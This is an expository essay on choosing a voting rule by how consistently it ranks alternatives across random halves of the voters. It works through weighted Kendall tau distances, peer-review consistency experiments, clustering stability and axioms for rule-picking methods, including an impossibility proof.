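In many settings no voter ranks everything. Astronomers who apply for time on the Atacama Large Millimeter Array, a radio telescope in Chile, review one another's proposals. In one round of 1,635 proposals, each reviewer ranked ten, and each proposal appeared in ten rankings. If coin flips assign the reviewers to two sides, all ten rankings of a given proposal have a 1 in 512 chance of landing on the same side, so this should happen to about three proposals in every split. No rule could sensibly place those proposals using the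 side that has no rankings of them, so it would be unfair to count the failure against any rule.

Berker and colleagues deal with this by giving each alternative a weight on each split. Let *t* be the number of rankings that include the alternative, and *m* the number on whichever side has fewer of them. The weight is

*w* = (γᵐ − 1) / (γ^(*t*/2) − 1),

with γ set to 2 in all their experiments. A pair in opposite orders then costs the product of the two alternatives' weights instead of one point. To make splits comparable, they divide the total by the largest distance that the split allows.

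For a proposal with ten rankings, the weights are:

| Rankings on each side | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.03 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 |

The second row, for instance, is (2⁴ − 1)/(2⁵ − 1), or 15/31. Moving a single ranking from an even split cuts the weight by about half, and reversing two proposals that each divide 4 and 6 is penalized by only 0.23 of a point. Only about a quarter of random splits divide ten rankings evenly, so most pairs count for much less than a full point. With γ just above 1, the weight for 4 and 6 would be about 0.8, a gentler discount that seems at least as easy to defend. An odd number of rankings can't be split evenly, so an alternative with seven has a weight of at most 0.68, from a split of 3 and 4, while one with eight can reach 1.

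The weights can change which rule looks better. Suppose that on some split one rule reverses two pairs of proposals, all of which divide 3 and 7, while another rule reverses a single pair in which both proposals divide evenly. Without weights, the second rule looks better because it has one point against it and the first has two. With weights, the second rule looks much worse because its one mistake counts as a full point, while the first rule's two mistakes add up to about 0.1.

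The idea of weighting the items in a ranking comes from Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings*. They had search engines in mind, and wanted moving a highly relevant document to increase the distance more than moving an irrelevant one by the same amount. Berker and colleagues instead use the weights to represent how much evidence each side has, which makes the treatment of ties more pressing. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) criticises Kumar and Vassilvitskii for assuming that ties are broken arbitrarily, which it calls unacceptable when many items have the same score. Plurality on telescope proposals is such a case, since 1,635 proposals share only eleven possible totals, from zero to ten first places. Breaking those ties at random would penalise plurality for noise that the random order introduced. The natural extension of the unweighted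 distance is to count a tied pair as half the product of its weights.

### Scores instead of rankings

When voters give marks rather than rankings, you can either turn each voter's marks into a ranking and proceed as before, or keep the marks and use AbC to choose among ways of combining them, such as the mean, the median or the maximum.

The two routes compare different rules, so they can lead to different decisions. Suppose four reviewers each give proposal *a* a 5, while proposal *b* receives an 8 and three 1s. If each side of the split gets two of the marks for each proposal, *b*'s mean is 4.5 on one side and 1 on the other, so *a* is ahead on both and the mean has a distance of 0. The maximum puts *b* ahead on the side with the 8 and *a* ahead on the other, for a distance of 1. AbC therefore selects the mean, and *a* wins. If the group had turned the marks into rankings first, it could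 not have compared the mean with the maximum, because the rankings would show only that three reviewers prefer *a* and one prefers *b*, not by how much.

A group can also split the marks on each proposal instead of splitting the reviewers. Berker and colleagues did this with marks from a different set of telescope reviews. For each proposal separately, they placed a random half of the marks on each side, leaving out one mark at random if the number was odd. Both sides then have the same number of marks for every proposal, so no weights are necessary. However, one reviewer's marks can fall on both sides. When reviewers are split, a harsh reviewer pulls down the proposals they read only on their own side. Splitting the marks spreads that harshness across both sides and hides some of the disagreement it would cause. A group worried about which reviewers it happened to recruit should probably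 split the reviewers.

### Winners and committees instead of rankings

The full Kendall tau distance counts a reversal at the bottom of a ranking as much as one at the top. That suits a group that will use the whole ranking, but a group filling one post cares only about who comes first. The simplest measure for that group is 0-1 loss, which is 0 if both sides of the split elect the same alternative and 1 if they don't. A group choosing several winners can use Jaccard dissimilarity, which is the number of alternatives that appear in exactly one of the two winning sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two sets of 240 winners share 160, each has 80 that the other lacks, so their dissimilarity is 160/320, or one half.

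These measures can disagree about which rule is more consistent. Suppose 20 voters rank three alternatives:

- 14 rank *a*, *b*, *c*;
- four rank *a*, *c*, *b*;
- one ranks *b*, *c*, *a*;
- one ranks *c*, *b*, *a*.

Under plurality, *a* has 18 first places and wins on both sides of almost every split. But *b* and *c* have one first place each, so their order depends only on which side of the split those two ballots fall, and plurality's split distance is 0.75. Under veto, *c* has 14 last places, *b* has four and *a* has two, so *c* nearly always finishes last. Only the order of *a* and *b* is in doubt, and veto's split distance is about 0.47.

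A group that wants a full ranking would therefore pick veto. If it wants one winner and uses 0-1 loss, plurality is better because its loss is almost zero, whereas veto elects different winners on the two sides in at least 22% of splits, and in more if the tie-break favours *b*. If the group wants a committee of two, veto is better again, because it elects *a* and *b* on both sides in at least 96% of splits. In half of the splits, plurality elects *a* with *b* on one side and *a* with *c* on the other, which gives a dissimilarity of 2/3.

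Here the choice has little practical effect, since *a* wins under both rules when everyone votes together. It also had little effect on the telescope proposals. Because the observatory funds a limited number of proposals, Berker and colleagues repeated their comparison using Jaccard dissimilarity on the top 240, and the order of the rules was similar to that under Kendall tau distance. This is some reassurance for panels that fund a similar share of a long list, but less so for an election with one winner, where swapping the top two candidates changes the outcome.

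Berker and colleagues suggest a compromise for single-winner rules. The group uses the rule to rank the candidates on each side of the split by electing a winner, removing it and repeating, then compares the two rankings with a distance that gives extra weight to first place. Putting all the weight on first place gives 0-1 loss, and equal weights give the ordinary distance. The group must also choose a weighting between these extremes before anyone sees the ballots.

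Another problem with 0-1 loss is that it treats all disagreements about the winner alike. If the two sides elect drafts of a text that differ only in the placement of a comma, the loss is 1, the same as for two drafts with nothing in common. Someone who submits near-copies of a popular draft could therefore make a rule look inconsistent and cause AbC to reject it. Berker and colleagues mention clone distance, from the work on composition consistency, as a possible remedy. It measures how dissimilar voters consider two alternatives, using only the alternatives' positions on the ballots, so nobody has to judge which drafts are alike.

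## Whether agreement between halves is a sign of a good rule

AbC is based on the assumption that a rule is better if its results repeat. Berker and colleagues support this with a statistical argument, a simulation, and precedents in peer review and data analysis. But while disagreement between halves is good evidence that a rule's results are unreliable, agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

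### The argument from variance

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average height of a town's residents from a random sample. An estimator is a recipe for turning the sample into an estimate. If *X* and *X*′ are its estimates from two independent samples of the same size, and *μ* is the value they average out to over many samples, then

E[(*X* − *X*′)²] = E[(*X* − *μ*)²] + E[(*X*′ − *μ*)²] = 2 Var(*X*).

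The gap between the two samples therefore reveals the variance, even though the analyst doesn't know the true height *θ*. The error that matters is the distance from *θ*, which is

E[(*X* − *θ*)²] = Var(*X*) + (*μ* − *θ*)².

The last term is the squared bias. It is zero for an unbiased estimator, whose estimates average out to the truth. Among unbiased estimators, the one that repeats best is therefore also the most accurate. The height of the first person in the sample is an unbiased estimate, and so is the average height of all 100 people, but the average has a hundredth of the variance. An estimator that always gives 170 cm repeats perfectly but may be badly wrong, so the argument works only once the analyst has excluded estimators like that.

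Berker and colleagues rely on neutrality and anonymity for this, but those axioms don't exclude systematic error. A rule that reverses the Borda ranking satisfies both. Reversing two rankings leaves the distance between them unchanged, so this rule has the same split distance as Borda on every profile, and AbC can't distinguish between them. Monotonicity would exclude the reversed rule, but it is a separate requirement from consistency.

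### A version for rankings

The formulas above don't apply directly to rankings, which are not numbers, but a similar result holds for a single pair of alternatives with a true order. Let *δ* be the probability that a rule orders the pair correctly on a random sample of voters, minus the probability that it orders it wrongly. If a tie counts as half a mistake, the rule makes (1 − *δ*)/2 mistakes on average. The average Kendall tau cost between its results on two independent samples of the same size is (1 − *δ*²)/2.

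| Correct | Wrong | *δ* | Average mistakes | Cost between two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.8 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Two samples show the size of *δ* but not its sign. A rule's average error is at least half the average disagreement between its results on the two halves, so high disagreement proves that the rule is often wrong. If the halves rarely disagree, the rule may be nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

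Even when *δ* is never negative, adding up several pairs can mislead. Suppose one rule orders each of two pairs correctly three times in four, while another always orders the first pair correctly but orders the second correctly only half the time. Both rules make half a mistake on average, but the halves disagree on an average of 0.75 pairs under the first rule and 0.5 under the second, so the second rule looks more consistent.

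AbC also has only one profile to work with. If the voters are a random sample from a larger population, the split distance is right on average, but it can be far off for a particular profile. With two alternatives and majority rule, the two sides contradict each other when the difference between their leads exceeds the overall lead. If coin flips assign the voters to sides, that difference behaves like heads minus tails. For example, if 60 of 100 voters prefer *a*, the overall lead is 20, and 100 coin tosses produce a bigger gap than that about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is a significance test. It measures how firmly the ballots support the result, assuming that the rule counts the right things.

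### Simulated voters with a known truth

Berker and colleagues tested whether more consistent voting rules are also more accurate by generating 50 elections from each of two noise models, Mallows and Plackett-Luce. Every election had 100 voters and 100 alternatives. Each voter ranked ten alternatives, and ten voters ranked each alternative, similar to how reviewers divide up papers. In the Mallows elections, each disagreement with the true ranking multiplied a ballot's probability by 0.4. In the Plackett-Luce elections, a voter ranked the better of two adjacent alternatives in the true ranking higher about 62% of the time, and the better of two alternatives ten places apart higher more than 99% of the time.

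They compared nine rules. For each rule, they estimated the split distance from ten random splits, then measured the distance between the true ranking and the rule's result on all the ballots. The two distances rose together. The maximum likelihood estimator for each model (Kemeny for Mallows, and a separate estimator for Plackett-Luce) tended to have the lowest values of both distances, so AbC would usually have found the right estimator without knowing which model had produced the ballots.

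This is real support, but it comes from favourable conditions. The simulated voters made independent errors around a single truth, and all nine rules reward alternatives for high places on the ballot, so *δ* was probably positive for most pairs. The experiment included no rule with a large systematic error, where the theory predicts trouble.

When there is no true ranking, consistency needs another justification. One is that a result should not depend on which people the organisers happened to ask. This is a good reason for a panel of reviewers drawn from a large pool, but a weaker one for a club in which every member votes, because nobody drew the members at random.

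### Panels that review the same papers

Peer review offers a precedent for treating disagreement as a fault. As chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Cortes and Lawrence divided the reviewers at random into two groups and had a committee from each group independently decide on the same papers, about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version run in 2021.

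| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 38.7% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but the small difference surprised many readers.

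Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counts these two as the only direct measurements. Using public scores, Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025. These estimates are exploratory and may be low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the comparable figure from the experiment was 26.6%.

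These experiments show that reviewers' decisions are partly arbitrary, but not that a more consistent process would choose better papers. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and looking only at accepted papers narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, agreement among reviewers was of little use in predicting which accepted papers would matter.

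The experiments also compared different people using the same procedure, whereas AbC compares different rules for the same people. Much of the disagreement may remain under any rule. Svege (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and attributed only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of particular reviewers. The applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% was unexplained. A panel should therefore expect some split distance even under the best available rule.

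### The precedent in clustering

Data analysts have used the same idea for longer in clustering, where its weaknesses are better understood. Clustering sorts data points into groups of similar points without labelled answers to learn from. The analyst usually has to choose the number of groups. A popular method is to cluster several random samples using each possible number and choose the number that gives the most stable groups.

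*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) illustrates the appeal of using agreement as a test. Suppose the points form four clumps at the corners of a square. An algorithm that looks for two groups can split the square horizontally or vertically, and the split will vary between samples. An algorithm that looks for five has to break up one of the clumps, and which one it breaks up will also vary. Only an algorithm that looks for four groups gives the same answer every time.

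The example works because the square is symmetrical. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proves that, with enough data, an algorithm of the usual kind is stable whenever a single clustering is best by the algorithm's own criterion. There can be a single best clustering even when the number of groups is wrong. Suppose points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, forming two groups. An algorithm told to find three must cut one of the stretches in half. Cutting either one is equally good, so the result is unstable, as it should be. But if the right-hand stretch holds slightly more of the points, cutting it becomes the single best answer, and the three-group result is stable even though the data still contain two groups.

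### Large electorates make most rules look stable

The same thing happens with voting rules. For example, a hundred copies of the nine-voter election have 400 voters who rank *a*, *b*, *c*; 300 who rank *c*, *b*, *a*; and 200 who rank *b*, *c*, *a*. The split distances below are close approximations.

| Rule | Ranking | Split distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.0002 |
| Instant runoff | *c*, *a*, *b* | 0.0009 |
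| Veto | *b*, *c*, *a* | 0.0009 |
| Kemeny | *b*, *c*, *a* | 0.0017 |
| Borda | *b*, then *a* and *c* tied | 1.0 |

Four of the five rules return the same ranking on both halves in about 999 of 1,000 splits, yet each of the three alternatives wins under at least one of these four rules. The plurality and veto rankings are exact opposites. If there is a true ranking, at least one of these rules is consistently wrong.

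With 900 voters, AbC picks plurality, so *a* wins, although five-ninths of the voters rank *a* last. With only nine voters, whose opinions were split in the same proportions, AbC preferred veto to plurality and Borda, and *b* won. All three of plurality's contests were uncertain with nine voters, while only one of veto's was in serious doubt. With 900, only each rule's closest contest is still in doubt, and plurality's is slightly more certain because its lead of 100 votes comes from 700 ballots, while veto's comes from 900. This difference in certainty has no bearing on whether first places or last places deserve more attention.

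The best reply is that AbC should choose only among rules the group already finds acceptable. A group that insists on electing Condorcet winners would have removed every rule here except Kemeny. This is a fair defence of AbC as one step in a longer procedure, but the earlier steps must then exclude any rule that is stable for bad reasons. Von Luxburg similarly argues that completely unstable clustering solutions deserve no consideration, but that the most stable of several stable ones is not always the best. A sensible policy for voting is to treat rules with negligible split distances as tied and choose among them on other grounds.

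AbC does avoid one problem that von Luxburg describes. Instability grows with the number of clusters even in data that have no clusters, so analysts should compare each score with a baseline. All neutral voting rules have the same baseline, because if ballots are pure noise, *δ* is zero and each pair adds half a point of disagreement on average.

### Divided minorities

Consistency can also count against a rule that represents a minority. Suppose 100 voters are filling two seats. Sixty of them rank *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. The other forty want *c* and *d*, but 21 put *c* first and 19 put *d* first. A rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates elects *a* and *b* by 60 points to 40, and the two halves elect opposite pairs in only about 4% of splits. Plurality elects *a* and *c*. Since *c* leads *d* by just two votes, the halves choose different minority candidates in at least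 64% of splits. AbC would therefore select the rule that gives the majority both seats.

Cortes and Lawrence raise a related worry about peer review. Committees will make errors, so some variation may be useful because it can stop them from rejecting a particular type of paper every time.

A random split doesn't disadvantage minorities merely because they are small. Each half contains about 20 of the minority's forty voters, and if 30 of the forty had put *c* first, plurality would have elected *a* and *c* on both sides almost every time, making it more consistent than its rival. Plurality is less consistent here because the minority is closely divided between *c* and *d*, and the distance measure counts a switch between them as heavily as the loss of the minority's seat. A group can use a measure that counts *c* and *d* as near-substitutes, such as clone distance, or it can require every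 candidate rule to provide proportional representation before running AbC.

### Half an electorate

AbC measures rules on halves of the group, but the group will apply the chosen rule to everyone. Von Luxburg warns that overly small samples can destroy the structure an analyst is looking for. The reversal between veto and plurality shows that the order of two rules can depend on the number of voters, so the most repeatable rule at half size may not be the most repeatable at full size.

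One check is to repeat the comparison on random quarters of the electorate. If the rules rank the same on quarters as on halves, there is more reason to expect that order to hold for the whole electorate, though it may not. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, for clustering, no general bound connects the stability of a finite sample to the true stability without strong assumptions about the data.

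Another option is the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that von Luxburg suggests for clustering. With *n* voters, the analyst draws *n* ballots at random with replacement, then repeats this to get a second full-sized electorate. This also prevents the two sides from being mirror images of each other. A rule then loses at most half a point per pair on average, so a rule that ties everything can never beat another rule. However, both samples come from the same ballots, so they agree too often. If a large population is evenly divided between two alternatives, two fresh electorates disagree half the time, but two bootstrap samples disagree only about a third of the time on average.

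### Errors that voters share

Comparing random halves can reveal only errors that differ between voters. If every reviewer overrates papers from famous laboratories, both halves will overrate them. Cortes and Lawrence use a statistical model that divides each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a part for the reviewer's general harshness, and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Once they removed harshness, the other two parts were about equal. They call the common part objective quality, but it would also include any prejudice that all the reviewers share.

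Discussion can create shared errors. Huang points out that the public conference scores were recorded after reviewers had seen one another's opinions, so agreement between them partly reflects mutual influence. AI reviewers may share errors even without discussion. *APRES* (2026) calls consistency a prerequisite for fair review and reports that committees of language models were more consistent than human ones. But Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found that such models' scoring errors are two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

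In AbC's defence, a bias that affects every ballot in the same way will usually distort every rule being compared, so it may not change which rule is best. This defence fails when the bias affects only part of the ballot. If voters tend to put a famous name first but judge the weakest alternatives carefully, plurality will make the same mistake on both halves, while veto may be less consistent but more accurate.

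A group that suspects such a bias can split the voters by region, profession or type of AI model instead of at random. Errors that only one half makes will then appear as disagreement. Honest differences of opinion will too, so this kind of split works better as a warning than as a way to select a rule.

### When some answers are known

If a group knows the right answers to some past questions, it can apply each rule to the old ballots and choose the one that comes closest to those answers, rather than inferring accuracy from consistency. Berker and colleagues mention work by Ioannis Caragiannis and others on a version of this problem, finding the positional scoring rule that best fits a partly known true ranking.

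Such a learned selector would reject the upside-down Borda rule, and it can detect errors that all the voters share. But the questions with known answers may be easier than the others, or different in kind. A forecasting team can wait to see what happens, but a city choosing a mayor never learns who the right winner was. A group that has answers to only some of its questions can use those answers to check whether the rules with low split distances were also the accurate ones before it relies on AbC for the rest.

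## What to require of the method that picks the rule

A group can require a rule picking rule, or picker, to satisfy axioms, just as it can with a voting rule. But few axioms for voting rules carry over unchanged, because a picker chooses among rules using ballots that rank only alternatives. Berker and colleagues therefore adapted two existing axioms and devised a third. Each concerns how the chosen rule should respond when the ballots change in some simple way, however those ballots were produced.

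### Turning every ballot upside down

Suppose voters know their favourites but fill in the rest of their ballots carelessly. The picker should choose plurality, which uses only first places. If every ballot is then reversed, the careful choices are all in last place, and the picker should choose veto. Reversal symmetry requires the picker to switch rules in this way whenever all the ballots are reversed.

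Every positional scoring rule has a reverse. Suppose first place earns 1 point and last place earns 0. If a rule gives *s* points to the *k*th position from the top, its reverse gives 1 − *s* points to the *k*th position from the bottom. With three alternatives, this means that if a rule gives *w* points for second place, its reverse gives 1 − *w*. Plurality and veto are each other's reverses, and Borda is its own. A picker satisfies reversal symmetry if, for any list of scoring rules that includes the reverse of each rule on it, reversing every ballot changes the picker's choice to the reverse of the rule it originally chose.

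In the nine-voter election, AbC chooses veto from a list of plurality, Borda and veto because veto has the lowest split distance, 0.85, and the result is *b*, *c*, *a*. When every ballot is reversed, plurality has the lowest split distance, also 0.85, so AbC chooses it and the result is *a*, *c*, *b*, the exact reverse. A group that always used plurality would get *a*, *c*, *b* from both the original and the reversed ballots. Donald Saari proposed in 1994 that a voting rule should reverse its result when all the voters reverse their rankings. Plurality doesn't meet this requirement, but if the method that picks the rule has reversal symmetry, then picking a rule and applying it does, even if some of the rules on the list don't.

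AbC satisfies the axiom because reversing both the rule and the ballots reverses the ranking, and reversing two rankings doesn't change the Kendall tau distance between them. The ranking reverses because an alternative that scores *t* under a rule with *n* voters scores *n* − *t* under the reverse rule on the reversed ballots. So on any split, plurality's distance on the original ballots equals veto's distance on the reversed ballots, and their average distances are equal too.

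Reversal symmetry excludes a picker that always returns plurality, but not one that always returns Borda. It also prevents a picker from using outside knowledge about voters. Organisers may know from experience that people think harder about their first choice than their last. They can use this when they list the candidate rules, for instance by leaving out veto, but a reversal-symmetric picker must treat the two ends of the ballot alike.

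### Ballots on which only first places carry information

Berker and colleagues make the idea of a careless ballot exact by shuffling a profile. They copy each ballot many times and reorder the alternatives below first place so that every possible order appears equally often among the copies. With three alternatives, six copies of the ballot *a*, *b*, *c* become three of *a*, *b*, *c* and three of *a*, *c*, *b*, so one can learn nothing about *b* and *c* from their positions on these six ballots.

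Plurality-shuffling consistency requires a picker to return plurality, and no other rule, on such a profile once there are enough copies of each ballot. The requirement applies to any profile that plurality ranks without ties and to any finite list of scoring rules that includes plurality.

For example, suppose two voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and one ranks *b*, *a*, *c*. With six copies of each ballot, shuffling produces 18 ballots: six *a*, *b*, *c*; six *a*, *c*, *b*; three *b*, *a*, *c*; and three *b*, *c*, *a*. The exact split distances are 0.18 for plurality, 0.28 for Borda and 0.89 for veto, so AbC chooses plurality.

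It does so because noise in the lower places has opposite effects on the two sides of a split. If one side gets more of the *a*, *b*, *c* ballots than of the *a*, *c*, *b* ballots, the other side gets fewer. Under a rule that gives different points for second and third place, this imbalance favors *b* on one side and *c* on the other, but it has no effect under plurality. Berker and colleagues prove that, with enough copies, disagreement is less likely under plurality than under any other scoring rule on the list.

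The axiom covers only the extreme case in which everything below first place is noise. Berker and colleagues would also like a picker to handle less extreme cases, for example by giving second and third place roughly equal weight when only those two are shuffled, but they do not prove that AbC does this.

A shuffled profile can also come from voters who considered every position carefully. Of the 12 voters who put *a* first, six may strongly prefer *b* to *c* and six may strongly prefer *c* to *b*. Their preferences cancel out, so plurality loses nothing by ignoring them in this election. But if the group keeps plurality for the next election and the two camps are no longer equal, the rule will ignore a real majority.

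### Pickers that maximise welfare

An older way to compare voting rules is by how well off they leave the voters. A welfare-maximising picker gives each possible result a score, or utility, for each voter based on that voter's ranking, and chooses the rule whose result has the highest total. If a voter's utility falls by one point for each pair of candidates that the result orders differently from their ballot, Kemeny wins or ties whenever it is on the list, because its ranking has the fewest such disagreements.

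Berker and colleagues prove that every welfare-maximising picker fails plurality-shuffling consistency, however it measures utility. The reason is that all scoring rules return the same ranking on a shuffled profile. With three alternatives and *N* ballots, an alternative with *p* first places comes second on half of the other *N* − *p* ballots. If second place is worth *w* points, its score is

*p* + *w*(*N* − *p*)/2 = *wN*/2 + *p*(1 − *w*/2).

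Only *p* varies between alternatives, and 1 − *w*/2 is positive, so the ranking follows the number of first places whatever *w* is. On the 18 ballots above, *a* has 27 Borda points and three last places, *b* has 18 points and six last places, and *c* has 9 points and nine last places. Every rule therefore returns the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* and has the same total utility, so the picker returns the whole list of rules.

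Berker and colleagues argue that the choice between these rules matters even if they all give the same result, because a group may want to commit to a rule for later profiles from the same source, which will be only approximately shuffled. Suppose nine new voters each put *a* first with probability 2/3 and *b* first with probability 1/3, then order the remaining two alternatives by tossing a coin. Alternative *a* wins about 86% of the time under plurality, but only about 71% under veto with ties broken at random. Berker and colleagues add that plurality is quicker to compute, as it needs only one entry from each ballot.

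The reply works for a group that keeps its rule and expects similar voters in future. A group that picks its rule afresh for each election gains only the saving in computation. Even the first kind of group can easily fix the defect by maximising welfare and using AbC to break ties. On a shuffled profile, all the scoring rules tie on welfare, so AbC selects plurality. This hybrid also satisfies reversal symmetry if its utilities don't change when the ballot and the result are both reversed. The theorem shows that welfare alone sometimes leaves the choice of rule open, which is a much weaker criticism than showing that it leads to a bad choice.

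In practice the two approaches may give similar results. An implementation of AbC was one of four winners in a 2024 social choice competition at IJCAI, an AI conference. The organisers scored entries partly by a welfare function they had announced beforehand. Berker and colleagues did not tune their entry to this function, yet it reached 99.71% of the utility of a rival method designed to maximise it. An ordinary rule such as Borda might also have come close, so the figure would mean more with such a rule's score for comparison.

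### When two electorates call for the same rule

Union consistency is the version of population consistency that applies to pickers. Suppose a picker returns a set of rules for each of two separate groups of voters. If the sets overlap, the picker must return exactly the shared rules when the groups vote together. Without this property, an official might change the rule by merging two districts that would each have used plurality.

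AbC fails union consistency. When there is only one voter, one side of every split is empty, so every rule has the same split distance and AbC returns the whole list of rules. Any electorate is a union of single voters, so if AbC satisfied union consistency, it would return the whole list for every electorate and could never choose between rules.

The same argument applies to a welfare-maximising picker with Borda and Kemeny on its list. Both rules return a lone voter's ranking unchanged, so they tie whenever there is only one voter. Union consistency would then make them tie for every electorate.

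A more general theorem explains why the axiom suits pickers so badly. In *Variable-population voting rules*, Pivato (2011) studied procedures that take any kind of vote and return any kind of outcome. A procedure that meets a form of neutrality satisfies the equivalent of union consistency exactly when each vote gives points to each outcome and the highest total wins. A picker of this kind would have to take each ballot on its own and award points to plurality, veto and the other rules. But it is hard to see how one ranking could be evidence for plurality over veto, because first places are informative or uninformative only in comparison with other people's ballots.

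### The proof that no picker has all three properties

Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous picker satisfies reversal symmetry, plurality-shuffling consistency and union consistency together. Their proof needs only two candidate rules (plurality and veto) and two groups of three voters.

- In the first group, two voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and one ranks *b*, *a*, *c*.
- In the second group, two voters rank *c*, *b*, *a* and one ranks *b*, *c*, *a*.

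Plurality ranks the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c* for the first group and *c*, *b*, *a* for the second, without ties. We then make 6*k* copies of each voter and shuffle second and third place, choosing *k* large enough for plurality-shuffling consistency to apply to both groups.

| Ranking | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 6*k* | 0 | 6*k* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 6*k* | 0 | 6*k* |
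| *b*, *a*, *c* | 3*k* | 3*k* | 6*k* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 3*k* | 3*k* | 6*k* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0 | 6*k* | 6*k* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 6*k* | 6*k* |

Suppose a picker has all three properties. Plurality-shuffling consistency requires it to return only plurality for each group. Union consistency then requires it to return only plurality when the groups vote together.

But the combined electorate contains every ranking equally often, so reversing all the ballots only changes who cast which one. An anonymous picker must therefore return the same rules after the reversal. By reversal symmetry, it must also return the reverse of those rules. Only the set containing both plurality and veto meets both conditions, which contradicts the previous step.

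Any two of the three properties are compatible. AbC satisfies reversal symmetry and plurality-shuffling consistency. A picker that returns plurality when it is among the candidate rules, and otherwise returns all of them, satisfies plurality-shuffling consistency and union consistency. The same picker with Borda in place of plurality satisfies reversal symmetry and union consistency. These last two pickers ignore the ballots.

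Berker and colleagues think union consistency is the requirement to give up. They argue that a rule that is appropriate for two sets of rankings separately may not be appropriate for their union, especially if the two sets have different distributions. The proof supports this, but it also shows that merging the groups destroys evidence about how people filled in their ballots. Each group's ballots give clear signs that only first places matter. The combined ballots don't, because voters whose last places alone were informative could have produced exactly the same ballots. Anyone who knows that the ballots came from different sources should therefore run AbC on each source separately before running it on the whole.

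### Properties that pass from the candidates to the result

A group that has chosen its candidate rules for their properties will want to know whether the combined rule, made up of the picker and its candidates, has those properties too. Berker and colleagues prove that, whichever picker the group uses, the combined rule has each of these properties if every candidate has it:

- if all the voters submit the same ranking, that ranking is the result (unanimity);
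- an alternative that more than half the voters rank first comes first;
- a Condorcet winner comes first;
- the alternative in first place belongs to the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it (the Smith criterion);
- if the head-to-head majorities form a ranking, that ranking is the result (pairwise majority consistency).

This holds because each property has the form "if the ballots are like this, the result must be like that". Whichever rule the picker chooses for a set of ballots meets the requirement on those ballots, so the combined rule does too. Caiata and colleagues call such properties intraprofile axioms, because one profile and its result are enough to reveal a violation.

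The guarantee holds only if every rule on the list has the property. In the 900-voter version of the nine-voter election, AbC chose plurality from a list that included Kemeny, and the Condorcet winner *b* came last. If the list had contained only Kemeny and Copeland, *b* would have come first whichever method picked the rule. Plurality also fails unanimity as defined here, because it ties *b* with *c* when every voter ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third.

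This is a good reason to choose the list carefully, but it doesn't favour AbC over other pickers, since it holds even if an official picks the rule arbitrarily. Anonymity and neutrality are a little more demanding because they also depend on the picker. AbC preserves both, but a picker that returns whichever rule ranks *a* highest treats the alternatives unequally, even if all the candidate rules are neutral.

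### Moving up the ballots and down the result

Monotonicity compares two profiles, one before and one after some voters raise an alternative. A picker may choose different rules for the two profiles, so the argument above does not guarantee monotonicity. For the same reason, it does not guarantee population consistency or independence of clones.

Berker and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the method chooses between plurality and veto, both of which are monotonic. Their example uses large electorates, but ten voters are enough.

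| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* |
| 1 | *d*, *c*, *a*, *b* | *d*, *c*, *b*, *a* |
| 1 | *d*, *c*, *a*, *b* | no change |
| 1 | *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* | no change |
| 3 | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* | no change |
| 3 | *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* | no change |

Before the change, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have zero, two, three and five last places respectively, while *a* and *b* tie with one first place each. Veto has a lower split distance than plurality (1.89 versus 2.26), so AbC chooses veto, and the resulting ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*.

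Two voters then move *b* up one place. The new ballots are the old ones reversed, apart from who cast them, so the two split distances swap and AbC chooses plurality. Now *d* has five first places, *c* has three, *b* has two and *a* has none, so the result is *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*. The extra support has moved *b* from second to third and reversed the ranking. Either rule used alone would have raised *b*. Under veto, it would have gone from second to a tie with *a* for first, and under plurality from a tie for third to third outright.

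The same ballots show that no anonymous picker with reversal symmetry preserves monotonicity, provided it returns a single rule on them. If it chooses veto before the change, it must choose plurality afterwards, and *b* falls as it does under AbC. If it chooses plurality before the change, it must choose veto afterwards, and the failure appears when the change is reversed. The two voters then move *a* up, which turns the right-hand column back into the left-hand one. Veto ties *a* and *b* for first on the right, but plurality ties them for third on the left, so the extra support moves *a* from first to third.

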